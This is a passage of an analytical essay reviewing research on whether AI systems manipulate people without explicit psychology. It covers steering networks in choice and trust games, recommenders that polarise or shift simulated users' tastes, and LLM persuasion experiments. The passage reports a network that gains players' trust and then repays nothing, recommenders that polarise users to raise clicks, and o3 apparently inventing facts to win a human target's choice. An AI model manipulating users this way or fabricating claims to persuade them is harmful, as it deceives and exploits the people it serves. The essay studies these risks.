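In the third game, a player invests money with a partner over ten rounds. The player starts each round with 20 units and can send some or all of them. The experimenter triples whatever the player sends. The steering network played the partner and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The predictor's data came from 232 people whose partner had repaid them at random. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment.

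The researchers trained one version of the steering network to earn as much as possible for itself. When a player invested very little in the early rounds, this version sometimes returned as much as 75%. A player who sent 4 units would then get 9 back and finish the round with 25. Later the network cut its repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 players than a partner that repaid at random.

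The network's inputs were the predictor's three internal numbers, its predicted probabilities, the latest investment and the round number. Training reinforced early generosity because it led to bigger investments in later rounds, and removed repayment in the tenth round because it could not lead to anything further. We can explain the network's behaviour this way without supposing that it had any concept of trust, although a person watching would probably say that it won the players' trust and then betrayed it.

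The result of this game is some evidence against the sceptic's view that manipulating a wary person requires beliefs about what that person thinks. The players had a reason to be wary, because their partner could keep everything they sent, and the network overcame their caution by giving up money at first. But it learned to do this in only one game, with five possible moves.

The researchers trained a second version of the network to make the two sides' total earnings equal, and the gap did shrink in games with 155 players. This version also repaid generously at first. If a player sends only 4 units, she keeps 16 and her partner has at most 12, so no repayment can make them equal. If she sends 10, the partner receives 30 and can return a third, which leaves both with 20. The network therefore had to raise investments before it could divide the earnings equally. The researchers trained both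 versions on the same predictor, so they could train a network for a new goal without collecting more data from people.

### Learning about people or about learners in general

Perhaps the two-button trick would work on almost anything that learns from rewards. If so, the steering network may have learned very little about people in particular.

Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the game with artificial learners that used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The learners kept an estimate for each button, much as the shop's program did for each of the two wordings of its offer. A steering network trained for these learners got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time.

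It used a different strategy, giving the target only a few rewards and the other button none in the first half of the game. This was enough to keep the learner choosing the target 70 to 80% of the time. Toward the end, it used up the other button's rewards while rewarding the target more often. People seemed to need more rewards early on to form a preference, and more careful timing afterwards.

The researchers then swapped the two steering networks. The network trained for Q-learners got the predictor of human choices to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, and the network trained for humans got the Q-learning model to choose it only 55.2% of the time. Both results come from simulations, since no human played against the network trained for Q-learners. Part of the remaining effect may come from tactics that would work on any learner. But most of each network's skill depended on the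 kind of learner it had trained against, so the network trained for humans had acquired a tacit model of humans.

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the tendencies their predictor learned are "distilled, implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases". A cognitive bias is a regular way in which people's choices depart from some standard of good reasoning, such as the extra weight they give to losses. Psychologists have named and described many of these biases, but the predictor was never given a list of them. If people in the records tended to switch buttons after one disappointing result, training would build that tendency into the network, mixed up with all the others. The researchers leave the relation between the network's tendencies and the known biases for future work, so they have not shown that it learned any particular one.

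The researchers could, however, describe the steering network's tactics in plain words after running simulations and watching what it did. Ryle's view of human skill would suggest this, that outsiders can explain a skill even when the network that has it can't.

### Would stated psychology have worked better?

The records of the 484 players came from a project that tested stated psychology in the same two-button game. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to design the schedule of rewards that would most strongly bias people toward one button. "Choice architects" would rely on psychological principles expressed in words, such as that first impressions count, while "choice engineers" would use a mathematical model that predicts how likely a person is to press each button.

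Entrants could submit a fixed schedule or a program that adapted to each player. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, and a good model lets an engineer search them in a way an architect can't. In simulations with a Q-learner, Dan and Loewenstein found that a fixed schedule designed for that learner produced a bias of 64%, compared with 55% for the simple principle of putting the target's rewards first and the other button's last. A schedule designed for the wrong model produced a bias of only 53%, which agrees with what Dezfouli and colleagues found when they swapped their networks.

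The organisers concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that engineering was the most successful method. The winning schedule used a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration). According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), it significantly outperformed the schedules based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

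The CATIE model contains a good deal of stated psychology. Its name stands for things that people do, including inertia (repeating a choice) and contingent average (judging an option by what happened in similar circumstances before). The research behind it, *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), explains people's choices by their efforts to find patterns, their tendency to change course after a surprise, and the "hot stove effect", in which people avoid an option after a bad experience and so never discover that it has improved. The CATIE schedule therefore shows the value of putting precise numbers on psychological principles, but it doesn't show that a system can do without those principles.

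*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), a second report from the competition, complicates the organisers' conclusion. It describes an adaptive program called RaCaS, which its designers wrote by hand from a principle they could state, that people are drawn to regularity. The program at first rewards every second press of the target button, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tries the other button, the pattern stops and resumes only once the player commits to the target again. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than with any other program or schedule in the competition, which tested 3,521 people.

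The designers got the idea from colleagues who tried out their earlier schedules and kept saying they had figured out the logic. Their best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, produced a bias of about 64%, which *Behind RaCaS* reports was not significantly different from the result of the winning fixed schedule. So the organisers' claim for engineering seems to hold only for fixed schedules, and even there the lead over the best intuitive entry may have been small.

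The RaCaS result of 69.8% is almost identical to the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues got from a network. The figures come from separate groups of players, so they don't establish that the two methods are equally good. But in this game, people who understood something about human motivation had no clear advantage over a network that couldn't state any psychology. Both methods also hid the other button's rewards when the player was committed to the target.

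An explicit model of psychology may be more useful when there is little data. In *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, Nofshin (2025) builds small, interpretable models of why people act against their own long-term goals. An AI that starts with such a model has less to learn about each new person and can begin to help before that person loses interest. By contrast, Dezfouli and colleagues had data from hundreds of earlier players of the same game.

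### Small games for small change

The players had little reason to examine the game carefully or resist being steered. Dezfouli and colleagues paid each of them 40 cents, plus one cent for every smiley face or unit of money they won. RaCaS players received similar pay. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the buttons won 28 rewards on average, while the rest won 24.6. A player who let the pattern guide her therefore lost around three cents.

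Someone deciding whether to hand over their savings would probably be more suspicious than the players in these games. They could also ask a friend, look up the other party or walk away, while the players could do none of these. But many everyday choices, such as whether to watch another video, are small, quick and repeated, like those in the games. The experiments are a better guide to how a machine might influence such everyday choices than to how it might carry out a fraud.

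The method may also be harder to apply outside a simple game, because the steering network learns only from the predictor and will pick up the predictor's errors. A predictor can guess a person's next move well and still behave quite unlike a person when it makes a whole series of moves itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) illustrates this with a two-button game in which the better button changes halfway through. A model that always predicts that people will probably repeat their last choice does reasonably well. When the same model plays the game itself, it picks a button at random and mostly sticks with it, even after the other button becomes the better one.

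Steering makes the problem worse, since it can push the predictor into situations absent from the original records. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their predictors small partly for this reason, and suggested collecting new data and retraining if people did not respond as expected. Their steering network did somewhat worse with people than with the predictor, which chose the target 76.4% of the time. They suggested this may be because the people they tested differed from those in the records. A conversation has many more possible moves than a game with two buttons, so the records would cover far less of it.

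Another fair objection is that experts on human behaviour set everything up. They chose games in which rewards were known to affect people's choices, gave the network control over those rewards and told it, in effect, which button to promote. All of that took psychological knowledge. But the researchers did not supply the tactics, such as burning rewards or waiting for an alternating player to leave a button. They had to study the network's simulated games to find them. A business could set up something similar with much less psychological knowledge. It would need records of what customers did, control over what they see and a number to increase.

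Advocates of human-blind AI could point out that these networks were not human-blind. Kumar and Garrabrant count anything a system learns from observed behaviour as a human model, and the predictor learned only from observed behaviour. The experiments therefore don't count against keeping such data away from an AI. But a verbal test would not have revealed what these networks had learned.

An inspector with access to the code would have had an easier time, because Dezfouli and colleagues kept the predictor, which modelled people, separate from the steering network. They note that a developer could instead train a single system to steer directly from existing records, but that their own design makes the tactics easier to interpret. A single network would mix what it had learned about people with everything else it used to choose its actions. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues,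 proposes looking for signs of steering in users' behaviour instead.

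## Do recommender systems exploit weaknesses they were never told about?

Recommender systems choose what people see next on platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and X. Like the networks in Dezfouli and colleagues' games, they learn from records of what people do. But they work with far more people, over years, and their owners earn more when users stay longer. If a machine can learn to exploit people without being able to state any psychology, recommenders have had an unusually good opportunity to do so.

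### What a recommender stores

A simple recommender stores a list of numbers for each user and another for each item. To predict how much a user will engage with an item, it multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Suppose a user's list is (0.9, 0.2), a betting clip's is (0.8, 0.1) and a cooking clip's is (0.1, 0.9). The betting clip scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the cooking clip scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the recommender shows the betting clip. If the user swipes it away, training adjusts the lists to lower that score slightly. Nobody decides what the first number stands for, though an analyst might later notice that it is high for clips about gambling and label it "gambling".

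Large platforms use bigger networks and predict particular actions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. X, as Twitter is now called, published the code for a newer system in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The documentation, xAI's *x-algorithm*, describes a network adapted from the language model Grok-1. The network uses a user's history to estimate the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The developers write that they "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

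Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it ranks higher in the feed. If people tend to reply when they are angry, the feed will fill with posts that make them angry. The company chose the weight for replies, but nobody had to know why people reply.

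Each of these numbers predicts what one account will do, such as "this account has a 4% chance of replying to this post." The prediction doesn't include a reason, so it isn't a statement about psychology. Engineers might work out from the high-scoring posts that people answer back when someone insults their side, but the recommender can rank posts without that knowledge.

### Finding a weakness, feeding it and creating one

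A recommender could find and exploit a weakness that someone already has, such as a gambler's difficulty in resisting betting clips after midnight. Showing him those clips every night might harm him far more than a single bad night would, even if his taste for gambling never changed. A recommender could also change people so that they click more readily later, for example by giving someone who has never gambled a taste for it.

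A recommender can find and exploit a user's weakness just by predicting well what the user will do now. For it to learn to change users, its training or selection has to account for later results, because that is when the gains from changing someone appear.

Suppose a recommender shows a user one of two items every day for ten days. Item A earns 0.6 clicks a day on average, for a total of 6.0. Item B earns 0.3 on the first day, but seeing it shifts the user's taste, so it earns 0.8 on each of the remaining nine days. Its total is 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5.

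A system that maximises today's clicks picks A on the first day. Because the user never sees B, his taste doesn't shift, and the system keeps picking A. A system that maximises the ten-day total picks B. It doesn't need to represent "taste" to do this. It could try each item on a thousand users for ten days and store the average totals, 6.0 clicks for A and 7.5 for B. Even a three-day total would be enough, since B is ahead by then, 1.9 clicks to 1.8.

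Researchers call a system that optimizes only for the immediate result "myopic". Making a recommender myopic reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If the system happens to show B once, perhaps because it occasionally shows items at random, B becomes the better choice for today's clicks too, and the system will keep showing it.

The arithmetic would be the same whether B was a betting clip or a string quartet. Many good tastes take some exposure to develop, so a recommender that changes people isn't necessarily exploiting them. To call it exploitation, we also need to know whether the change made them worse off, or whether they would object to it if they understood it.

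### Recommenders that learn to change simulated users

Simulated users are the easiest way to test whether a learning algorithm would discover a strategy like B. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in a row and earns a reward for clicks. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each simulated user has a probability of clicking on each type. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other types. The researchers added a rule, inspired by research on social media, that people become more attached to their own side when they see articles from the opposing side. They capped the click probabilities at 75%.

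The recommender used Q-learning, like Dezfouli and colleagues' artificial learners. Its only inputs were the number of articles it had shown from each source and the number the user had clicked from each, six counts in all. It had no information about opinions or the polarisation rule.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users were now much more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to centrists, whom its choices could not polarise.

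An invented calculation shows how polarising a user first could increase total clicks. Without any polarisation, showing a strong-left user 30 left-wing articles would produce 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose showing eight right-wing articles first were enough to raise the user's probability of clicking left-wing ones to 75%. Those eight would produce 0.8 clicks on average and the remaining 22, all left-wing, would produce 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

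The recommender used the same three stages on types of user absent from its training, so it had not just memorised a schedule for each person. Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a good score didn't require polarising users. A simple program that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, scored about as well. Yet the Q-learning recommender learned the polarising strategy each time they retrained it.

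Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much such a strategy could harm simulated users. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and used a model from economics in which users gradually adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Users whose tastes lay in some parts of the circle also chose more consistently, which made them more valuable to the recommender.

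The researchers compared a myopic recommender with one that maximised long-term engagement. They scored users' choices by the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender that earned reward on all three measures.

| Measure | Myopic | Long-term engagement | Long-term, all three measures |
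|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but the choices it led users to make had no value when judged by their original tastes. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less far. The recommender rewarded on all three measures largely avoided the problem, but got about 30% less engagement than the long-term one.

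Carroll and colleagues also showed that a recommender could learn to shift tastes without practising on the users. They trained a predictor on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then trained a long-term recommender against the predictor. On the original simulated users, this recommender scored 6.40 for engagement and −1.24 when judged by the users' starting tastes. Dezfouli and colleagues had used the same two steps to steer real people in their games. However, the predictor in the recommender study was built to represent preferences, because the researchers wanted to measure how preferences changed.

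### Selection can make a short-sighted system act far-sightedly

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated how an obvious precaution, training recommenders only on immediate clicks, could fail. They observe that a system judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

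One test is a game that an agent plays against its own past choices. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Cooperating loses the agent half a point immediately but earns it a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should always defect, and with ordinary training the agents almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, an automated form of outer-loop selection in which a program trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best and makes small random changes to the training settings. Agents that happened to cooperate had collected the benefits by the time the program compared scores, so it copied them. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, even though each one still learned only from immediate reward.

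A myopic Q-learner with no outer loop learned to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which scored 0, and defection after defection, which scored −0.5. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting or better, although defecting would have gained half a point in any single round. A myopic recommender that keeps showing item B after trying it once benefits from its own past choices in a similar way.

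Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing a user an article always increased interest in its topic, and users who saw articles they liked visited more often while others visited less. The recommender was a small network trained to predict the next click. Adding population-based training made its predictions improve faster, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of people using the site change faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. In weaker ones, population-based training reduced the change in users.

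The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each recommender to a different copy of the environment after every step, so it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they run A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use these tests to find ranking algorithms that keep people coming back. If one version happens to make users more dependent on the feed, and the test runs long enough for this to affect how often they return, the company may adopt that version without knowing why it did better, even if the algorithm predicts only the next click.

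Studies with simulated users can show that this kind of exploitation is possible, but not whether it happens in practice. In all these studies, the researchers wrote the rules by which users changed, and the recommenders learned to exploit them. Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their simulated users, Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulating preferences would be rewarded, and Krueger and colleagues made users change in response to their news site. Real people might change too slowly for a recommender to detect it, or for reasons unrelated to what it shows them.

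### Do feeds give people what they want?

If a feed exploits people's weaknesses, they should choose different content from what it shows them when they stop to think about it. Milli and colleagues used this idea to test Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and reported what emotions each one expressed, what emotions it caused in them, and whether they wanted to see more like it.

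The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary), and by 0.75 for political tweets. The algorithm's choices were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents. The comparison controls for whom people chose to follow, so a preference for angry accounts doesn't explain the result.

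Overall, users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm switched on, so it increased use of the site while showing people political tweets they said they wanted less.

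This is the best evidence here that a real feed exploits a weakness, and it applies mainly to political tweets. Overall, the algorithm was slightly better than a chronological feed at giving people what they asked for, which looks more like ordinary preference satisfaction. Survey answers also don't always reveal what people really want, since someone might enjoy a furious argument and be embarrassed to admit it.

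Milli and colleagues also built a third feed by choosing, from the roughly twenty tweets they had for each user, the ten that the user most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may therefore endorse, on reflection, their appetite for seeing their opponents criticised. If so, a feed that supplies such criticism isn't bypassing their judgement, even if it is bad for politics.

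Twitter's engineers chose to predict replies and lingering, based on the very general psychological belief that people engage with what interests them. The algorithm could learn from users' behaviour which tweets had those effects. The study didn't look inside the algorithm, so it can't show how much of the extra anger came from the learned predictions and how much from the way engineers had combined them. It also examined only one moment in time and couldn't measure any influence an algorithm may have had on whom users followed in the first place.

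### Do feeds change what people think?

Evidence from YouTube mostly contradicts a major public worry about recommenders, that they lead people step by step down "rabbit holes" toward extreme material. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes the researcher Manoel Ribeiro's conclusion that a person who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than usual. These findings suggest that people who watch extreme videos are largely satisfying preferences they already have.

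*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that directly tested the effect of recommendations on opinion. Nearly 9,000 participants used a site that imitated YouTube, with recommendations adjusted to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes. They watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. Liu and colleagues found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect.

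This counts against the idea that a short run of one-sided videos can easily change someone's politics. It is little evidence about whether a recommender can learn to exploit people, because the researchers decided what kind of recommendations to show, and no algorithm was searching for the videos that would most affect each viewer. A change that takes months also wouldn't show up after 23 minutes of viewing.

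Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random. X let users choose between the two feeds at the time, so some participants had to switch from their usual feed while others kept it.

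Among the 1,206 people who had previously used X's chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. There was no detectable change in their party loyalties, their feelings about the opposing party, or their wellbeing.

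Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the views of people who had been using it. The study's likeliest explanation is that the algorithm had already changed whom they followed. It showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear even in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

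This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one left political attitudes unchanged. If an algorithm's effect lasts after the algorithm is removed, an experiment that only removes it will not detect that effect. But people on X had chosen their original feeds, and those who preferred the chronological one may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but acknowledge that personality might account for part of the asymmetry.

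The X experiment shows that a real feed can change people and that the change can persist. It resembles item B in that early exposure altered what users saw later. It is much less clear whether the experiment shows exploitation. The researchers didn't ask participants if they were glad to have found the new accounts, and people often follow someone because they like what that person posts. The experiment also didn't establish that the algorithm promoted activists because doing so would increase engagement later. It might have promoted them because their posts attracted clicks immediately, with the change in opinion as a side effect.

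The source of the feed's political slant is also uncertain. It could have come from users' behaviour, if conservative posts attracted more engagement, or from decisions made inside the company. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the results may depend on what a platform's owner wants, although an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment also took place more than two years before X announced that it had removed its hand-engineered features, so it doesn't test a feed that relies almost entirely on learned predictions.

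Gauthier and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder posts on X. Moving posts that expressed hostility toward political opponents or opposition to democracy up or down the feed changed how users felt about the other party. The researchers supplied the psychology by deciding in advance which posts were likely to matter. The study shows that a feed's order can affect such feelings, but not that a recommender would find this effect on its own.

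A more direct test would give real users either a myopic recommender or one trained on long-term engagement, with the same posts available to both. If the long-term recommender first showed people things they rarely clicked on, then got more engagement because their tastes had changed, it would be doing what the simulated systems did. Researchers would also need to ask the users, before and after, what they wanted to see. The YouTube and X experiments measured whether recommendations changed people's opinions, and the Twitter study measured whether people wanted what they got, but none compared recommenders that optimized engagement over different lengths of time.

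## Do language models persuade by reasoning about minds?

A recommender system can only choose among things that other people have made. A chatbot writes its own messages and can change its approach after every reply, which gives it many more ways to steer someone. But it can also explain loss aversion to anyone who asks, so we can't conclude from a chatbot's manipulation that an AI could manipulate people without being able to state any psychology.

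But a system can know some psychology without using it, like a salesman with a psychology degree who gives every customer the same pitch. Studying language models can help answer the narrower question of whether persuading people depends on working out what they believe and want. The sceptic thinks it does, at least when the person is wary.

### A game that rewards asking questions

Researchers usually test a language model's theory of mind by giving it a story and asking what a character believes. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, examined whether a model could use knowledge of someone's beliefs to achieve a goal. Their game, MindGames, tests planning theory of mind, the ability to find out what someone believes and wants, then plan actions to change those beliefs or desires.

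In the game, a persuader tries to get a "target" to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three things the target may like or dislike, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. One scenario is about a school's lunch menu. In the invented example below, the target likes all three things equally, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A.

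| Proposal | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare | Score on what the target knows | Score on all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | +1 (unknown to target) | +1 (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | +1 | −1 (unknown to target) | 1 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C, but will choose B if the persuader reveals everything. To get A chosen, the persuader must reveal that A helps the budget and that C is bad for animals, and withhold B's advantages. A then scores 1 and the others score 0. If the persuader reveals only one of these two facts, there is a tie and the target stays with C.

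A persuader who reveals facts at random will rarely win. In Moore and colleagues' calculation, two of the nine facts are necessary, two are fatal and five are irrelevant. After *n* random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the chance of having avoided both fatal facts is (7/9)ⁿ. If the persuader has avoided them, the chance that both necessary facts have come up is 1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ. The chance of winning is the product of the two, which is largest when *n* is 6, at about 0.221 × 0.340, or 7.5%.

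The game has two conditions. The persuader can see what the target knows and likes in the "revealed" condition, but has to find out in the "hidden" condition. In the first experiments, the target was a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values. It treated whatever it was told about the proposals as true and answered questions truthfully, but it gave no information unless asked, and charm and urgency had no effect on it. A persuader in the hidden condition therefore had to ask questions to win consistently.

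### A model that argued before it asked

The 124 people who played as persuaders won 29% of their games in the hidden condition and 22% in the revealed condition, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual results ranged from no wins to a win in every game. OpenAI's o1-preview, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of working before it answers, won 78% of its games in the revealed condition but did no better than chance in the hidden one.

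In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI. It won 65% of games in the revealed condition and 6% in the hidden one. In the hidden condition, people asked about the target's knowledge or values 6.1 times per game and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 times and disclosed 5.3 facts.

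For example, in one hidden-condition game that o3 lost, it spent its first three messages praising proposal A for speeding up AI development and increasing public trust. In the fourth, it asked how the target felt about those effects and learned that the target disliked both. o3 then argued that faster progress would bring a calmer period sooner, but this had no effect because the target was a program with fixed values.

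### People were easier to persuade than the program

In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people. Each target received a set of values to act on and the same partial information, and could earn a dollar by choosing the best proposal for those values. In the third experiment, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated with a survey, so persuaders could try to change what the targets cared about as well as what they knew.

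| Target | Condition | o3's success rate | Human persuaders' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, o3 won 6% of games against the program but 51% against people with assigned values, while asking even fewer questions, an average of 0.4 per game. In both experiments with human targets, its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed condition but could be due to chance in the hidden condition. The 94% represents only 18 games, 17 of them wins.

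The researchers also calculated what the program would have chosen given the same facts as the people with assigned values. In the hidden condition, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in about 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. People chose the proposal more often than that, so something besides the disclosed facts influenced them.

Part of the explanation is innocent. When two proposals were tied, the program kept its first choice, while a person could agree to the one the persuader wanted without losing anything. People also volunteered what they cared about, so o3 had less need to ask. Across the second experiment, the person's choice was never worse for the target than the program's, and in 19% of games it was better.

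The transcripts from the third experiment are more worrying. In one, a person asked o3 how a plan for ocean energy would help marine life. It replied that the turbines' frames would act as artificial reefs and that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. Persuaders received information only on whether each plan would raise or lower energy production, the health of marine ecosystems and the income of coastal communities, so o3 appears to have made these details up. The person asked several more questions and chose the plan.

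### Associative and causal theory of mind

Moore and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Someone with a causal theory of mind understands beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, and can work out what a person would do if one of them changed. An associative theory of mind consists of learned links between cues and behaviour. A manager who notices that her staff approve more plans after lunch, and schedules her meetings accordingly, needs only an association. If she realises that one colleague opposes a plan because he thinks it will lead to job losses, and shows him that it won't, she is using a causal theory of mind.

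On this account, people have both kinds, while o3 relies on associations. It can match a proposal to someone's preferences when given both, and it can use arguments that tend to work on people, but it doesn't learn about an unfamiliar mind by asking questions. The account resembles Penn and Povinelli's view that chimpanzees follow rules about behaviour without any concept of what others see. A tacit model of humans would also contain associations of this kind.

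Human persuaders asked fewer questions when they could persuade without them. They asked about 1.6 questions per game in the hidden condition of the second experiment and 1.3 in the third, compared with 6.1 against the program. Moore and colleagues take this to mean that even people make the effort to plan around someone's beliefs only when the situation demands it.

The evidence that o3 persuaded people without asking many questions is stronger than the evidence that it lacked a causal theory of mind. As the researchers acknowledge, o3 might have failed against the program because it was bad at planning several steps ahead or lost track of who knew what. It might also have expected the target to explain what they wanted without being asked, as an ordinary conversational partner would.

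Some variations on the game in the 2025 study support these alternatives. When Moore and colleagues made o1-preview choose on each turn between asking for information and disclosing it, the model won 80% of its games in the hidden condition. When they first showed it an example of a successful game, it won 60%. A simple hint to ask about preferences did not help. There were only 20 games of each kind, but the results suggest that o1-preview could use information about a target's mind but usually failed to seek it. This weakness is much less reassuring than an inability to reason about minds, because a developer might fix it with a better prompt.

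Another problem is that the researchers discarded many of the games with human targets. In the second experiment, they dropped 182 of 413 because the target's first choice did not fit the assigned values, and in the third, they dropped 224 of 422 because it did not fit the target's survey answers. This was reasonable, since those targets may have misunderstood the task or held values that the survey missed, but it left between 18 and 62 games for each type of persuader and condition. Dropping the games doesn't seem to have hidden a weakness in o3, because its lead in the hidden condition of the third experiment became statistically significant when the researchers put them back in. However, some of the restored targets may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start, which would inflate the success rates.

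OpenAI has since replaced both o1-preview and o3 with stronger models, which may not share their failure to ask questions. The older models' success in persuading people is less likely to become outdated, because it shows that a system can persuade people without making much effort to find out what they think. A later model that also asks good questions wouldn't change that.

### Arranging what others will believe

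A newer model did much better on a different test of planning around beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked six models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects around. To make Olivia falsely believe that a clock is in a hotel lobby, for instance, a model could put the clock there while she watches, send her out, and then move it to the kitchen. Harder goals involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

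GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals, and it was the only model to do better than a group of 40 people recruited online. But the people's success varied less when the researchers moved the same kinds of problem from a hotel to a hospital or a military base.

Slater and colleagues also turned each goal into a set of questions. A model read a story in which the goal had been met, then had to say where everything was and what each character believed. The 440 goals that included a false belief allow a direct comparison between a model's ability to answer questions about beliefs and its ability to produce those beliefs.

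| GPT-5 on goals that included a false belief | Achieved the goal by acting | Failed to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered all the questions correctly | 276 | 62 |
| Answered at least one incorrectly | 74 | 28 |

GPT-5 achieved 82% of the goals whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had answered incorrectly. Its answers were therefore a weak predictor of what it could do, which suggests that questioning a system is a poor way to certify it. The answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less successful model, were more predictive. It achieved 52% of the goals whose questions it had answered correctly and 31% of the others.

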